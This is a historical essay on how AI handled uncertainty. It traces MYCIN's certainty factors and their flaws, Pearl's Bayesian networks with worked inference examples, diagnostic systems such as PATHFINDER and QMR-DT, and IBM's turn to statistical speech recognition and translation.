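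In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman uses news of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to show what can go wrong. Radio, television and a newspaper each report that thousands of people have died. If each report has a factor of 0.6 (an invented figure), two of them combine to 0.84 and all three to 0.936. But if all three got the story from the same telephone interview, there is only one piece of evidence. The factor should then stay near 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.936.

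David Heckerman, then at Stanford, worked out exactly what the formula takes for granted. It helps to start from the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem says that evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by λ. Heckerman showed that if one reads a positive certainty factor as 1 − 1/λ, MYCIN's formula follows from Bayes' theorem, because

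x + y − xy = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − 1/(λ₁λ₂).

Combining factors is therefore the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. A factor of 0.6 corresponds to λ = 2.5, and three reports with that factor combine to give 2.5³, or about 15.6. Someone who initially thought the story had a 10% chance of being true should raise that to 22% after one report. Treating the three reports as separate evidence raises it to 63%.

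Multiplying is correct only if the reports are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, concluded that this is rarely so in practice. With three or more competing hypotheses, it is nearly impossible. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), give an example with three jars of jelly beans. One jar holds a black bean and a white one, another holds two white beans, and the third holds two black. You pick a jar at random and draw a black bean. The chance that you have the mixed jar is still one in three, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" needs a factor of 0. But if you had already drawn a white bean and put it back, the black one would prove that the jar is mixed, and the factor would have to be 1, while MYCIN allows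 only one factor per rule.

Shortliffe and Buchanan's original definition had other faults. It divided the rise in a hypothesis's probability by the largest rise possible. J. Barclay Adams, of Massachusetts General Hospital, noticed in 1976 that this can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. In Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. Their factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. Heckerman found that the result also depends on the order of the evidence. Starting from a probability of 40%, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 gives 41%, while the reverse order gives 76%.

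MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors to coarser scales. When they used only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in only three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that one drug often covers many organisms, that a conclusion usually came from a single rule, and that chains of rules were short. Adams also suspected that short chains had helped MYCIN, and expected the method to do worse in many other fields. Some of the factors reflected more than belief. For example, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because that infection is so often fatal.

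### Why an uncertain rule can't stand alone

A program that knows parallel lines never meet, and that two particular lines are parallel, can conclude that those two lines never meet. It can do this regardless of how it learned that the lines are parallel, which Pearl called detachment, and regardless of what else it knows, which he called locality. Certainty factors extend both properties to uncertain rules, but Pearl argued that neither property holds for such rules.

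Suppose that the probability of a burglary given an alarm is 0.4. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, points out that we can treat this as the rule "if the alarm sounds, believe in a burglary to degree 0.4" only if we are certain of the alarm and have no other evidence. Given further evidence e, we need the probability of a burglary given both the alarm and e, which can be completely different.

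In an example that Pearl and Heckerman both used, Mr. Holmes gets a call from a neighbour who can hear his burglar alarm. Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set it off, turns on the radio, and hears that there has been one. He becomes less worried about a burglary, since the earthquake could explain the alarm. "If there is an earthquake, the alarm sounds" and "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglary" are both sensible rules of thumb, but a program that chains them will treat the news as further evidence of the alarm, and so of a burglary.

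One could add the rule "if there is an earthquake, there is a burglary" with a negative factor, −0.7, so that news of an earthquake lowers belief in a burglary. But if nobody had telephoned Holmes, the new rule would still lower his belief in a burglary, even though an earthquake would then have no bearing on whether there was one. The only complete fix is to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz note that if Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues.

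Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, finds the same pattern wherever one effect has several possible causes. Rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass. If your shoes are wet, you may infer wet grass and then suspect rain. If you know only that the sprinkler was on, you may also infer wet grass, but you should not then suspect rain. The conclusions you may draw from wet grass depend on how you came to believe the grass was wet, and a program that applies detachment discards that information.

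Certainty factors also made experts express their knowledge in the harder direction. MYCIN's rules run from symptom to disease, but doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. That frequency is also fairly stable, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom changes with how common that disease is and how common the other diseases that cause the symptom are.

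### The quarrel over probability, 1985 to 1988

By the mid-1980s AI researchers had many methods for handling uncertainty. Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic gave sentences degrees of truth. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's belief functions let a reasoner assign belief to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among the members. This is useful when a test shows that an infection is bacterial but not which bacterium caused it. The MYCIN team admired this theory and noticed that it included parts of their own as special cases.

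*In Defense of Probability* (1985), by Peter Cheeseman of SRI International, called all these schemes unnecessary: "probability is all that is needed." Cheeseman thought many objections came from treating a probability as a frequency. On that view, it makes little sense to ask for the probability that a particular patient has meningitis, because the patient either has it or doesn't. The question does make sense if a probability is a degree of belief. Cheeseman also claimed that default logic was easier to understand as a kind of probabilistic reasoning. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), the statistician Dennis Lindley challenged supporters of the rival methods to find anything those methods could do that probability couldn't do better.

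Cheeseman restated the case in 1988 in the journal *Computational Intelligence*, which printed it with replies. One was Joseph Halpern's "Let Many Flowers Bloom", whose opening the blogger gusl quotes. Halpern considered probability the best available and best understood method, and suspected it would win out in many applications. But he didn't think this made it right for every application, or for every part of one. He also saw unsolved problems in how to get the probabilities and how a program could compute with them. Cheeseman and Lindley had mostly argued about which theory gives the right answers, so their arguments didn't answer these practical doubts.

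In 1985 researchers interested in these questions held a workshop in Los Angeles, where Heckerman presented his analysis of certainty factors. It grew into an annual conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Not all of the early participants favored probability. *Responses to “An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty”* (1988) lists two papers from the volume published after the first meeting, Cheeseman's attack on fuzzy reasoning and a paper by Zadeh offering "a negative view" of whether probability was sufficient.

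Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) did the most to settle the matter. It opens by contrasting two approaches to uncertainty. Extensional systems, such as MYCIN, attach a number to each sentence and calculate the number for a compound sentence from those of its parts. This is quick but leads to errors like the one about Holmes's earthquake. Intensional systems attach weights to possible worlds, which gives the right answers but had seemed infeasible to compute. Most of the book explains how a graph can make intensional systems practical.

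The influence of Bayesian networks spread quickly. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh quotes Russell's comparison of Pearl with George Boole, who gave logic a notation and a way of calculating, as Bayesian networks did for probability models. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which gives a lot of space to probabilistic methods, appeared in 1995 and soon became the standard undergraduate text. Even Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that Bayesian networks (also called belief networks) overcome many of the limitations of that method.

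### What a Bayesian network stores

Pearl was not the first to draw such graphs. Heckerman traces them back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921, with several independent rediscoveries in the 1960s. Pearl's 1986 paper explains why they define a consistent set of probabilities. For any list of uncertain quantities x₁ to xₙ, in any order, the rules of probability guarantee that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

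This saves nothing yet, since the last factor alone needs a number for every combination of all the earlier quantities. But often only a few of these matter directly. If we know whether the alarm sounded, then whether there was a burglary makes no difference to the chance that a neighbour calls. The quantities that do matter directly are the node's parents, and the modeller draws an arrow from each of them. Dropping the rest leaves the factorization formula:

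P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

An expert can therefore fill in one small table at a time, without checking it against the others, and the tables always combine into a single joint distribution. Other ways of dividing up the work lack this guarantee. For example, someone who specifies separate joint probabilities for each pair among three quantities will usually contradict themselves.

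Thirty yes/no variables have 2³⁰ possible combinations of values. Listing the probability of every combination takes 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or 1,073,741,823, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the last one follows from the others. In a Bayesian network where no node has more than three parents, each node's table needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values, so the whole network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240.

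The standard teaching example, which Russell and Norvig's chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* credits to Pearl, "a resident of Los Angeles", has arrows from burglary and earthquake to alarm. The probability of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake 0.002. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 if there is only a burglary, 0.29 if there is only an earthquake and 0.001 if there is neither. The weight of the world with a burglary, no earthquake and an alarm is then 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.94, or about 938 in a million. Four worlds contain an alarm:

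| Burglary | Earthquake | Days per million with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.9 |
| yes | no | 938.1 |
| no | yes | 579.4 |
| no | no | 997.0 |

The alarm sounds on about 2,516 days in a million, and a burglary occurs on 940 of them, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 940/2,516, or about 0.374.

Now the radio reports an earthquake, which leaves only 581.3 of those days. A burglary occurs on 1.9 of them, so its probability falls to about 0.003. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, leaving little reason to suspect a burglar. Researchers call this explaining away. Nobody wrote a rule connecting earthquakes with burglaries, and the two remain independent when nothing is known about the alarm.

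### Why monotonic logic can't explain away

First-order logic can't withdraw a conclusion like this, because it is monotonic. If the alarm and some general rules entail a burglary, they still entail one after we learn of an earthquake.

A more careful author could limit the rule to alarms without an earthquake, but that brings back the qualification problem, since Holmes can't conclude anything until he has proved that there was no earthquake. The network avoids this choice because it never asserts that there is a burglary. The probability of a burglary given only an alarm is still 0.374 after the radio report, but Holmes now needs the probability given both the alarm and the report.

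Non-monotonic logics can withdraw conclusions, and in 1987 Pearl tried to make one of them handle explaining away. He labeled each default rule as running from cause to effect or from effect to cause. A program that believed something only because it had predicted it from a cause could not then reason back to a different cause. If it predicted wet grass because the sprinkler was on, for example, it would not go on to infer rain. But some causes are weak. Learning that a boy's father is a professor of English gives some reason to expect that the boy can read. If a test then shows that he reads well, we should still conclude that he is probably over seven. By contrast, a burned-out starter fully explains why a car won't start, and leaves no reason to suspect the battery. Pearl conceded that labels can't separate these two cases without some measure of how strong each cause is.

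### Reading independence from the graph

One can tell which quantities in a network are independent without doing any arithmetic. To the alarm network, add two neighbours, John and Mary, who may each telephone on hearing the alarm. Evidence can travel along a path between two nodes unless something blocks it, and whether a node on the path blocks it depends on the arrows:

- **Chain** (burglary → alarm → John calls). The path is open, but knowing whether the alarm sounded blocks it.
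- **Common cause** (John calls ← alarm → Mary calls). This is open too, and blocked in the same way. Mary's call makes John's more likely only as long as we are unsure about the alarm.
- **Common effect** (burglary → alarm ← earthquake). Here it is the other way round. The path is blocked until we learn something about the alarm, and then it opens. A call from John is enough to open it, because the call is evidence of the alarm.

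Two nodes are independent given what we know if every path between them is blocked, a test called d-separation. Geiger, Verma and Pearl's *d-Separation* gives an algorithm that finds every independence implied by the graph, in time proportional to the number of edges. Pearl thought people judge dependence in much the same way. Someone who hesitates to put a number on a probability can usually say at once whether one thing is relevant to another. The graph holds these judgments and the tables hold the numbers, so carelessly chosen numbers don't change the judgments.

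### Computing an answer

Adding up the weights of all the relevant worlds works for a small network but takes too long for a large one. Variable elimination gets the same answer by summing over one variable at a time, as early as possible.

Suppose we know only that John has called. In the textbook's version, he calls with probability 0.90 if the alarm sounds and 0.05 if it doesn't. To find the probability of a burglary, we sum over the other unknown variables. Mary's call drops out immediately, because the probabilities that she calls and that she doesn't add up to 1.

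Next we eliminate the alarm. For each combination of burglary and earthquake, we work out how likely John is to call, whether or not the alarm sounds. With a burglary and no earthquake, this is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.849. The other three combinations work the same way:

| | Earthquake | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.8575 | 0.849 |
| No burglary | 0.2965 | 0.05085 |

We eliminate the earthquake variable by averaging each row, with a weight of 0.002 for the first column and 0.998 for the second. This gives 0.8490 for a burglary and 0.0513 for no burglary. We then multiply by the prior probabilities, 0.001 and 0.999, to get 0.000849 and 0.05129, and rescale these to add up to 1. The probability of a burglary after John's call is only 0.016, because he often calls when there is no alarm.

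The reduction in work is small here but can be enormous. In a chain of 30 yes/no quantities, each elimination involves a table of four numbers, while direct addition goes through up to a billion worlds. The order of elimination also matters. If one disease has 29 possible symptoms, eliminating the disease first creates a table with an entry for every combination of symptoms, which is 2²⁹ entries, or over 500 million. Eliminating the symptoms first keeps the tables small. In some networks, every order leads to a huge table.

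Pearl's method, belief propagation, finds the probabilities of all the nodes at once. Each node exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Each node keeps the support from its causes separate from the support from its effects, and multiplies the two to get its belief.

Pearl illustrates this with a murder that has three suspects. Based on the other evidence, the probabilities that each was the last to hold the weapon are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A laboratory compares the fingerprints and reports matches of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Multiplying the pairs gives 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.676, 0.254 and 0.070. If a second laboratory independently reports 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, the node also multiplies by these numbers, and the first suspect's probability drops to 0.516.

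The last person to hold the weapon was probably the killer. Pearl puts the probability at 0.8 and gives each of the other two suspects 0.1. The network therefore weights the first report by these probabilities before passing it to the node for the killer's identity. The number for the first suspect becomes 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75, and the other two become 0.61 and 0.54. The report is now weaker evidence about the killer than about the fingerprints, as it should be.

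Some researchers had feared that such messages would create a loop in which a hypothesis strengthened its predictions and the predictions strengthened the hypothesis. Keeping the two kinds of support apart prevents this, because no node sends a neighbour's own evidence back to it. In a network with only one path between any two nodes, the messages settle on the exact probabilities in time proportional to the longest path. Exact inference is harder in networks with several paths. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published what became the usual exact method for these networks, which merges nodes into clusters until the clusters form a tree and is fast when the clusters are small.

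### Probability was not easier to compute

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that could do it in polynomial time for every network would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that seem to require exponential time, and few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

Cooper's proof uses a Bayesian network to represent the problem of whether a list of propositional clauses can all be true together. Each variable in the clauses becomes a node with no parents and a probability of one half of being true. Each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when at least one of its alternatives is true, and a final node is true exactly when all the clauses are. The final node has a probability above zero of being true only if some assignment of truth values to the variables makes every clause true. Computing that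 probability therefore solves the logical problem and also gives the number of such assignments.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a posterior probability to within any fixed margin below 0.5 is also NP-hard. A program that always outputs 0.5, whatever the evidence, is never off by more than 0.5, so in the worst case it is hard to guarantee a smaller error than that program does.

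Probability therefore did not displace logic because it was easier to compute. *A Tractable First-Order Probabilistic Logic* (Domingos and Webb, 2012) describes both first-order logic and graphical models as intractable. It also cites a 1996 result by Dan Roth showing that probabilistic inference can be hard even where logical inference is easy. Probabilistic inference amounts to counting possible worlds, and even approximate counting is intractable for some sets of Horn clauses with at most two literals each. A program can check the same clauses for consistency in time proportional to their length.

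Bayesian networks have one computational advantage over first-order logic, which is that the calculation always ends. They share this advantage with propositional logic because they are propositional too. They were slower than the certainty factors they replaced, since MYCIN needed only a little arithmetic for each rule.

A better explanation is that a network defines the correct answer before anyone chooses an algorithm, so researchers can measure the error of an approximation. The worst cases for inference are also not typical. Sparse networks with few loops allow fast exact inference, and many early applications stayed close to that form. How far this extends is open to dispute. Domingos and Webb report that few real domains fit the kind of graph for which exact methods are fast.

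### PATHFINDER and QMR-DT

PATHFINDER helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from what they saw under a microscope. Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani developed it in the 1980s. It covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 features. It is an unusually good test case because its builders tried several kinds of inference on the same problem.

The first version used logical rules and did not handle uncertainty. For the second, the team compared certainty factors, belief functions and idiot Bayes, and idiot Bayes did best. About one case in ten still went wrong because the expert had given a probability of zero to something unlikely but possible. Like a strict logical rule, a probability of zero rules out a possibility regardless of later evidence. The third version kept idiot Bayes but used more carefully chosen probabilities.

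The fourth version was a Bayesian network, which could represent features that tend to occur together. The expert spent about 8 hours settling the vocabulary, 35 drawing the graph and 40 supplying some 14,000 probabilities. The expert could supply a probability every ten seconds only because Heckerman had devised ways to give a single answer for many similar diseases at once.

Heckerman and Nathwani published an evaluation in 1992, using 53 cases that other doctors had referred to a specialist. On a scale of 0 to 10, the idiot-Bayes version's diagnoses scored an average of 7.9 and the network's scored 8.9. The network was at least as accurate as the expert who had supplied its knowledge. Fifty-three cases from one branch of pathology are modest evidence, but they show that the extra work of building the graph was worthwhile. Both versions were probabilistic, so the study did not compare probability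 with logic. PATHFINDER also still assumed that each patient had only one disease, which is reasonable when diagnosing a single lymph node but not when diagnosing patients on a hospital ward.

QMR-DT, which Michael Shwe and colleagues published in 1991, dropped that assumption. It was a probabilistic version of Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a diagnostic program for internal medicine, and of QMR's predecessor INTERNIST-1. Those programs used their own scoring scheme, and Horvitz and Heckerman had shown in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* that INTERNIST-1 treated pieces of evidence as separable in the same way as MYCIN. QMR-DT's network had more than 500 diseases in its top layer, about 4,000 findings in its bottom layer, and some 40,000 arrows from diseases to the findings they can cause.

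If 20 diseases can cause a fever, a full table for fever needs 2²⁰ numbers, more than a million. QMR-DT used a shortcut called noisy-OR. Each disease present has its own chance of causing the fever, and the patient has no fever only if none of them causes it. If one disease causes fever 80% of the time and another 50%, a patient with both has no fever with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This takes one number for each arrow, plus one for causes the network leaves out. The team took the numbers for the arrows from QMR's existing disease profiles and estimated how common each disease is from hospital discharge statistics.

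Computing the posteriors was harder. When a finding is present, evidence for one possible cause makes the others less likely, as with the burglary and the earthquake, so the program has to consider all the possible causes together. Heckerman found an exact algorithm for networks of this form, but its running time doubles with each finding that is present, and difficult patients have dozens. The team used random sampling instead. Replacing QMR's home-made scoring scheme with probability theory had made the assumptions explicit, but QMR-DT was only roughly as accurate as QMR on cases from medical teaching material.

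## Statistical models learned from data overtake hand-written rules, 1975 to 2012

PATHFINDER and QMR-DT were better ways of recording what experts already knew. Speech researchers, meanwhile, had been choosing a simple probabilistic model and letting a program set its parameters from recordings. Much of the later success of probabilistic methods came from this kind of learning, which began more than a decade before Pearl's 1988 book. Its most influential practitioners, at IBM, didn't regard their work as AI, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM.

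### A hidden Markov model with two states

A speech recognizer receives sounds and has to work out the words behind them. A hidden Markov model treats each sound as evidence of a hidden state that changes from moment to moment. Suppose a speaker is always producing either a vowel or a consonant, and a microphone reports only "loud" or "quiet". The first sound is equally likely to be a vowel or a consonant. After that, the speaker stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and switches with probability 0.3. A vowel is loud with probability 0.9 and a consonant with probability 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.)

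The microphone reports "loud" and then "quiet". Four hidden sequences could have produced this:

| Hidden sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel, vowel | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.0315 |
| Vowel, consonant | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.1080 |
| Consonant, vowel | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.0030 |
| Consonant, consonant | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.0560 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.1985, which is the total probability of hearing "loud, quiet". A vowel followed by a consonant accounts for 0.108 of that, so its posterior probability is 0.108 / 0.1985, or about 54%.

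IBM's recognizers divided each second of speech into 100 steps. Even with two possible hidden states per step, one second allows 2¹⁰⁰ hidden sequences. Each state depends directly only on the one before, so variable elimination along the chain is fast, and a program doesn't have to list every sequence.

A hidden Markov model is a Bayesian network with an arrow from each state to the next and another from each state to its sound, but speech researchers were using it before Pearl developed his networks. Its success therefore supports graphical models as mathematics, but does not show that Pearl's programme of encoding expert knowledge had won.

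### Fitting the numbers by maximum likelihood

The usual way to set the numbers is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. When the states are labelled, these values can be found by counting. Suppose nine of ten labelled vowels are loud. If p is the probability that a vowel is loud, the likelihood of this data is p⁹(1 − p). This is about 0.001 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 1. It peaks at 0.039 when p is 0.9, the proportion of loud vowels in the data.

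Nobody labels every hundredth of a second of speech, so the program has to count states it can't observe. It starts with a guess at the model's probabilities, uses them to compute the posterior probability of each state at each step, and adds up these posteriors as fractional counts. In the example, the first sound is a vowel with probability 0.703 and the second with probability 0.174, so the program counts 0.877 vowels, of which 0.703 are loud. It then changes its estimate of the probability that a vowel is loud from 0.9 to 0.703/0.877, or about 0.80. It re-estimates the other probabilities in the same way.

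One round of this raises the probability of hearing "loud, quiet" from 0.20 to 0.40. The method, called expectation-maximization, never lowers the likelihood, but it can get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. Further rounds push the likelihood towards 1, so the model assigns almost no probability to any other pair of sounds after training on only two sounds. A model with many adjustable numbers needs a lot of data to prevent this.

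### IBM's speech group

In 1971 a study group chaired by Allen Newell advised builders of speech systems to draw on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. ARPA, the US defence research agency, then funded a project to build such systems. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), by Xuedong Huang, James Baker and Raj Reddy, describes two of the systems built at Carnegie Mellon, which took opposite approaches. Hearsay had many semi-independent modules, each covering its own area of knowledge. Baker's Dragon system, published in 1975, represented every level as a hidden Markov process nested inside the next, so a single calculation could weigh all the levels together.

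Many experts thought hidden Markov models were too crude, since linguists knew that no natural language has a grammar as simple as a Markov process. Huang, Baker and Reddy reply that the model is an approximation, not a theory of language. If an earlier part of a sentence affects what comes later, the designer can include it in the hidden state.

IBM started its own speech group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, soon took charge. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the group saw speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given a sound signal A, the recognizer looks for the string of words W that maximizes

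P(A | W) × P(W).

By Bayes' theorem, the word sequence W with the highest posterior probability given the sound is the one that maximizes the product of two factors. The acoustic model gives the first factor, the probability of the sound if the speaker said W. IBM built this model from hidden Markov models. The language model gives the second factor, the probability that a speaker would say W.

A linguist in the group had promised to "just make a little grammar" for the language model, but never did. The group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. Many perfectly good trigrams never occur in the text, and a probability of zero would make it impossible to recognize them. IBM therefore mixed three estimates:

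P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in the text, and the three weights λ add up to 1. A trigram that never appears in the text still gets some probability if its last word is common. This crude model could choose the right spellings in "Twenty two people are too many to speak to", even though "two", "too" and "to" sound the same. The group had about 100 million words of text to count, from legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases.

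An IBM abstract from 1985, *Speech recognition by statistical methods*, describes a 5,000-word dictation system based on an "information theoretical (rather than expert system)" approach, with every parameter estimated from data. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) reported that the system got 2.9% of words wrong with a 5,000-word vocabulary and 5.4% with 20,000 words. The conditions were favourable, because the seven speakers all belonged to the research group, had each spent about 20 minutes training the system on their own voice, and read prepared sentences with a pause after each word.

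The systems in ARPA's contest had vocabularies of about 1,000 words, but they had to recognize continuous speech. IBM attended the project's meetings but didn't compete, so there is no direct comparison between its system and theirs. Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best of the ARPA systems, while other accounts put Harpy and Hearsay-II ahead. The contest wasn't a clean test of rules against statistics either, because Harpy combined hand-built knowledge with a single overall search like Dragon's.

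The best evidence comes from an experiment at IBM. For the group's original word models, an expert wrote down the sequence of speech sounds in each word, and a hidden Markov model represented each sound. In *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (1988), Bahl, Brown and colleagues replaced the expert's sounds with 200 very short ones that a program had found by grouping similar stretches of recorded speech. For each word, the program then chose the sequence of these units that made sample recordings of the word most probable. For eight speakers who had not contributed to those recordings, the error rate fell from 3.5% to 2.5%.

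Both versions were probabilistic and used the same trigram model, so the improvement came from learning something that an expert had previously written by hand. Bahl and colleagues describe such expert knowledge as subjective, hard to extract and prone to error, much as the builders of expert systems had found.

Speech recognition kept improving after IBM's early work. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the mid-1990s, reports that word error rates had fallen more than fivefold in a decade. By the end of the 1990s, people could dictate continuous speech to a home computer. Hidden Markov models remained the core of most recognizers until neural networks replaced them in the 2010s.

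### Parsing and translation

Jelinek's group was "sure" that grammar would improve on trigrams, but it wanted to learn the grammar from data too. In 1987 it commissioned the University of Lancaster to make a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. The group asked for quantity over quality. The annotators were local housewives rather than linguists, and Jelinek expected their mistakes to cancel out.

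A statistical parser uses a treebank to choose between possible structures. In "she saw the man with the telescope", either she or the man may have the telescope. A hand-written grammar allows both readings and needs another rule to choose. A statistical parser can count how often phrases beginning with "with" attach to the verb or to the noun in similar treebank sentences, and prefer the more common structure. IBM's treebank led to a parser called SPATTER. Its author, David Magerman, reported in 1995 that it did significantly better than IBM's own grammar-based parser on sentences from computer manuals. According to Haigh, statistical parsing had already displaced hand-crafted rules in mainstream research by about 1992.

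The group also began work on translation in 1987, using almost the same formula as for speech. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that maximizes P(F | E) × P(E), as if the speaker had thought in English and a noisy channel had turned the words into French. The training data came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its proceedings in both languages.

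Nobody had marked which French word translates which English one, so the program had to infer the matches using expectation-maximization. Suppose it has only two phrase pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first it treats all three French words as equally likely translations of "the". But "la" appears in both pairs, as "the" does, so its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round and to 3/5 after two.

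IBM submitted its first results to a conference in 1988. An anonymous reviewer rejected them, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". In 1969, Noam Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, according to Ney (2012) in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*. Ney says most experts in language processing and AI agreed with Chomsky.

In ARPA's 1992 and 1993 evaluations, IBM's statistical system produced more fluent translations from French than Systran, an established rule-based system, but conveyed the meaning less accurately. By 2009 the statistical approach was, in Jelinek's words, "clearly dominant" in both speech recognition and translation.

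Some of this success came from choosing easier problems. Church (2011), who helped lead the turn to statistics around 1990, explains this choice in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*. Huge quantities of text were becoming available, and funders wanted reliable results after AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s. Church's generation therefore set aside the hardest questions about meaning and picked "low hanging fruit", such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb.

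A trigram model can't handle "the dogs that chased the cat were tired", for example, because the two words before the verb are "the cat", which would usually be followed by "was". Chomsky had raised such objections in the 1950s. Church thinks they were correct, but reports that attempts to handle these unusual cases tended to break more sentences than they fixed.

### Why learning suits probability

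Jelinek could expect annotators' mistakes to cancel out because a few exceptions lower a probabilistic model's likelihood without ruling the model out. Suppose 100 sounds are labelled "vowel", and 99 of them are loud. If the labels are right, the logical rule "all vowels are loud" is false, and it would be equally false with 50 exceptions. A probabilistic model in which vowels are loud with probability 0.99 makes this data about 1,250 times as probable as one in which the probability is 0.9, so the data can still favour a nearly perfect rule over a mediocre one. The model can accommodate the one quiet sound whether it is a whispered vowel or was labelled by mistake.

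Likelihood also changes gradually as a model's parameters change. Moving p from 0.90 to 0.91 improves it slightly, so a program can find good values by taking many small steps, even for thousands of parameters. This works less well for logical rules, because adding one condition can change hundreds of conclusions at once, and a rule that needs only one more condition to be perfect may score no better than a very bad one.

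Probability loses this advantage if a model assigns some events zero probability, which is why IBM mixed its trigram estimates with simpler ones. A program that learns logical rules can also count a rule's errors instead of rejecting the rule after the first one, and researchers who tried to learn logic from data did roughly that.

### Inductive logic programming

Stephen Muggleton named this field in 1991, building on work from the previous two decades. An inductive logic programming system receives some background facts, along with positive and negative examples of a relation. It looks for rules that, together with the background facts, entail every positive example and no negative one. For example, it might know who is whose parent and have a few examples of grandparents. It could then find

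Parent(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, z) ⇒ Grandparent(x, z).

Hidden Markov models and ordinary Bayesian networks are propositional, so they cannot express this first-order rule. A person can also read and check the rule.

The approach had successes in chemistry, where the way atoms connect matters greatly. In 1996 Ross King, Muggleton and two colleagues used a program called Progol to predict which of 230 compounds cause genetic mutations. Chemists had divided the compounds into 188 that suited statistical regression and 42 that didn't. On the 188, Progol was as accurate as the best statistical and neural-network methods, without the special variables that experts had designed for those methods. On the other 42, it was significantly more accurate than regression or a neural network, and it produced a rule about molecular structure that chemists could understand.

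Noise was a serious problem. If one grandparent in a thousand is mislabeled, the correct rule no longer meets the definition of success. A system that requires a perfect fit must then add conditions that happen to exclude the bad example, or store it as an exception. Practical systems relaxed the definition. Progol scored a rule by the number of positive examples it covered, minus the number of negative ones and a penalty for length. A short rule that covers 500 positive examples and one negative one scores far higher than a rule that lists the examples one by one.

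Such scores work much like likelihood with a preference for simple models. Inductive logic programming thus coped with noise partly by borrowing from statistics, but it still expressed its conclusions in logic. Deduction still took computing time, because the program had to work out what each candidate rule entailed before scoring it. Progol's data set of 230 compounds was also tiny beside IBM's 100 million words. The method suited problems with little data and a lot of structure, whereas speech and text provided enormous amounts of data with many errors.

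### What the publication counts show

The change is easiest to date in language processing. David Hall, Daniel Jurafsky and Christopher Manning analysed papers in computational linguistics from 1978 to 2006 in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008). They found that probabilistic methods began to rise in 1988, while research on semantics and understanding fell sharply between 1978 and 2001. According to Church, they trace the start to two papers from 1988, one by IBM's translation group and one by Church. Pearl's book appeared in the same year, but language researchers seem to have got their probability from speech engineers. (The program that sorted the papers into topics was itself a graphical model learned from text.)

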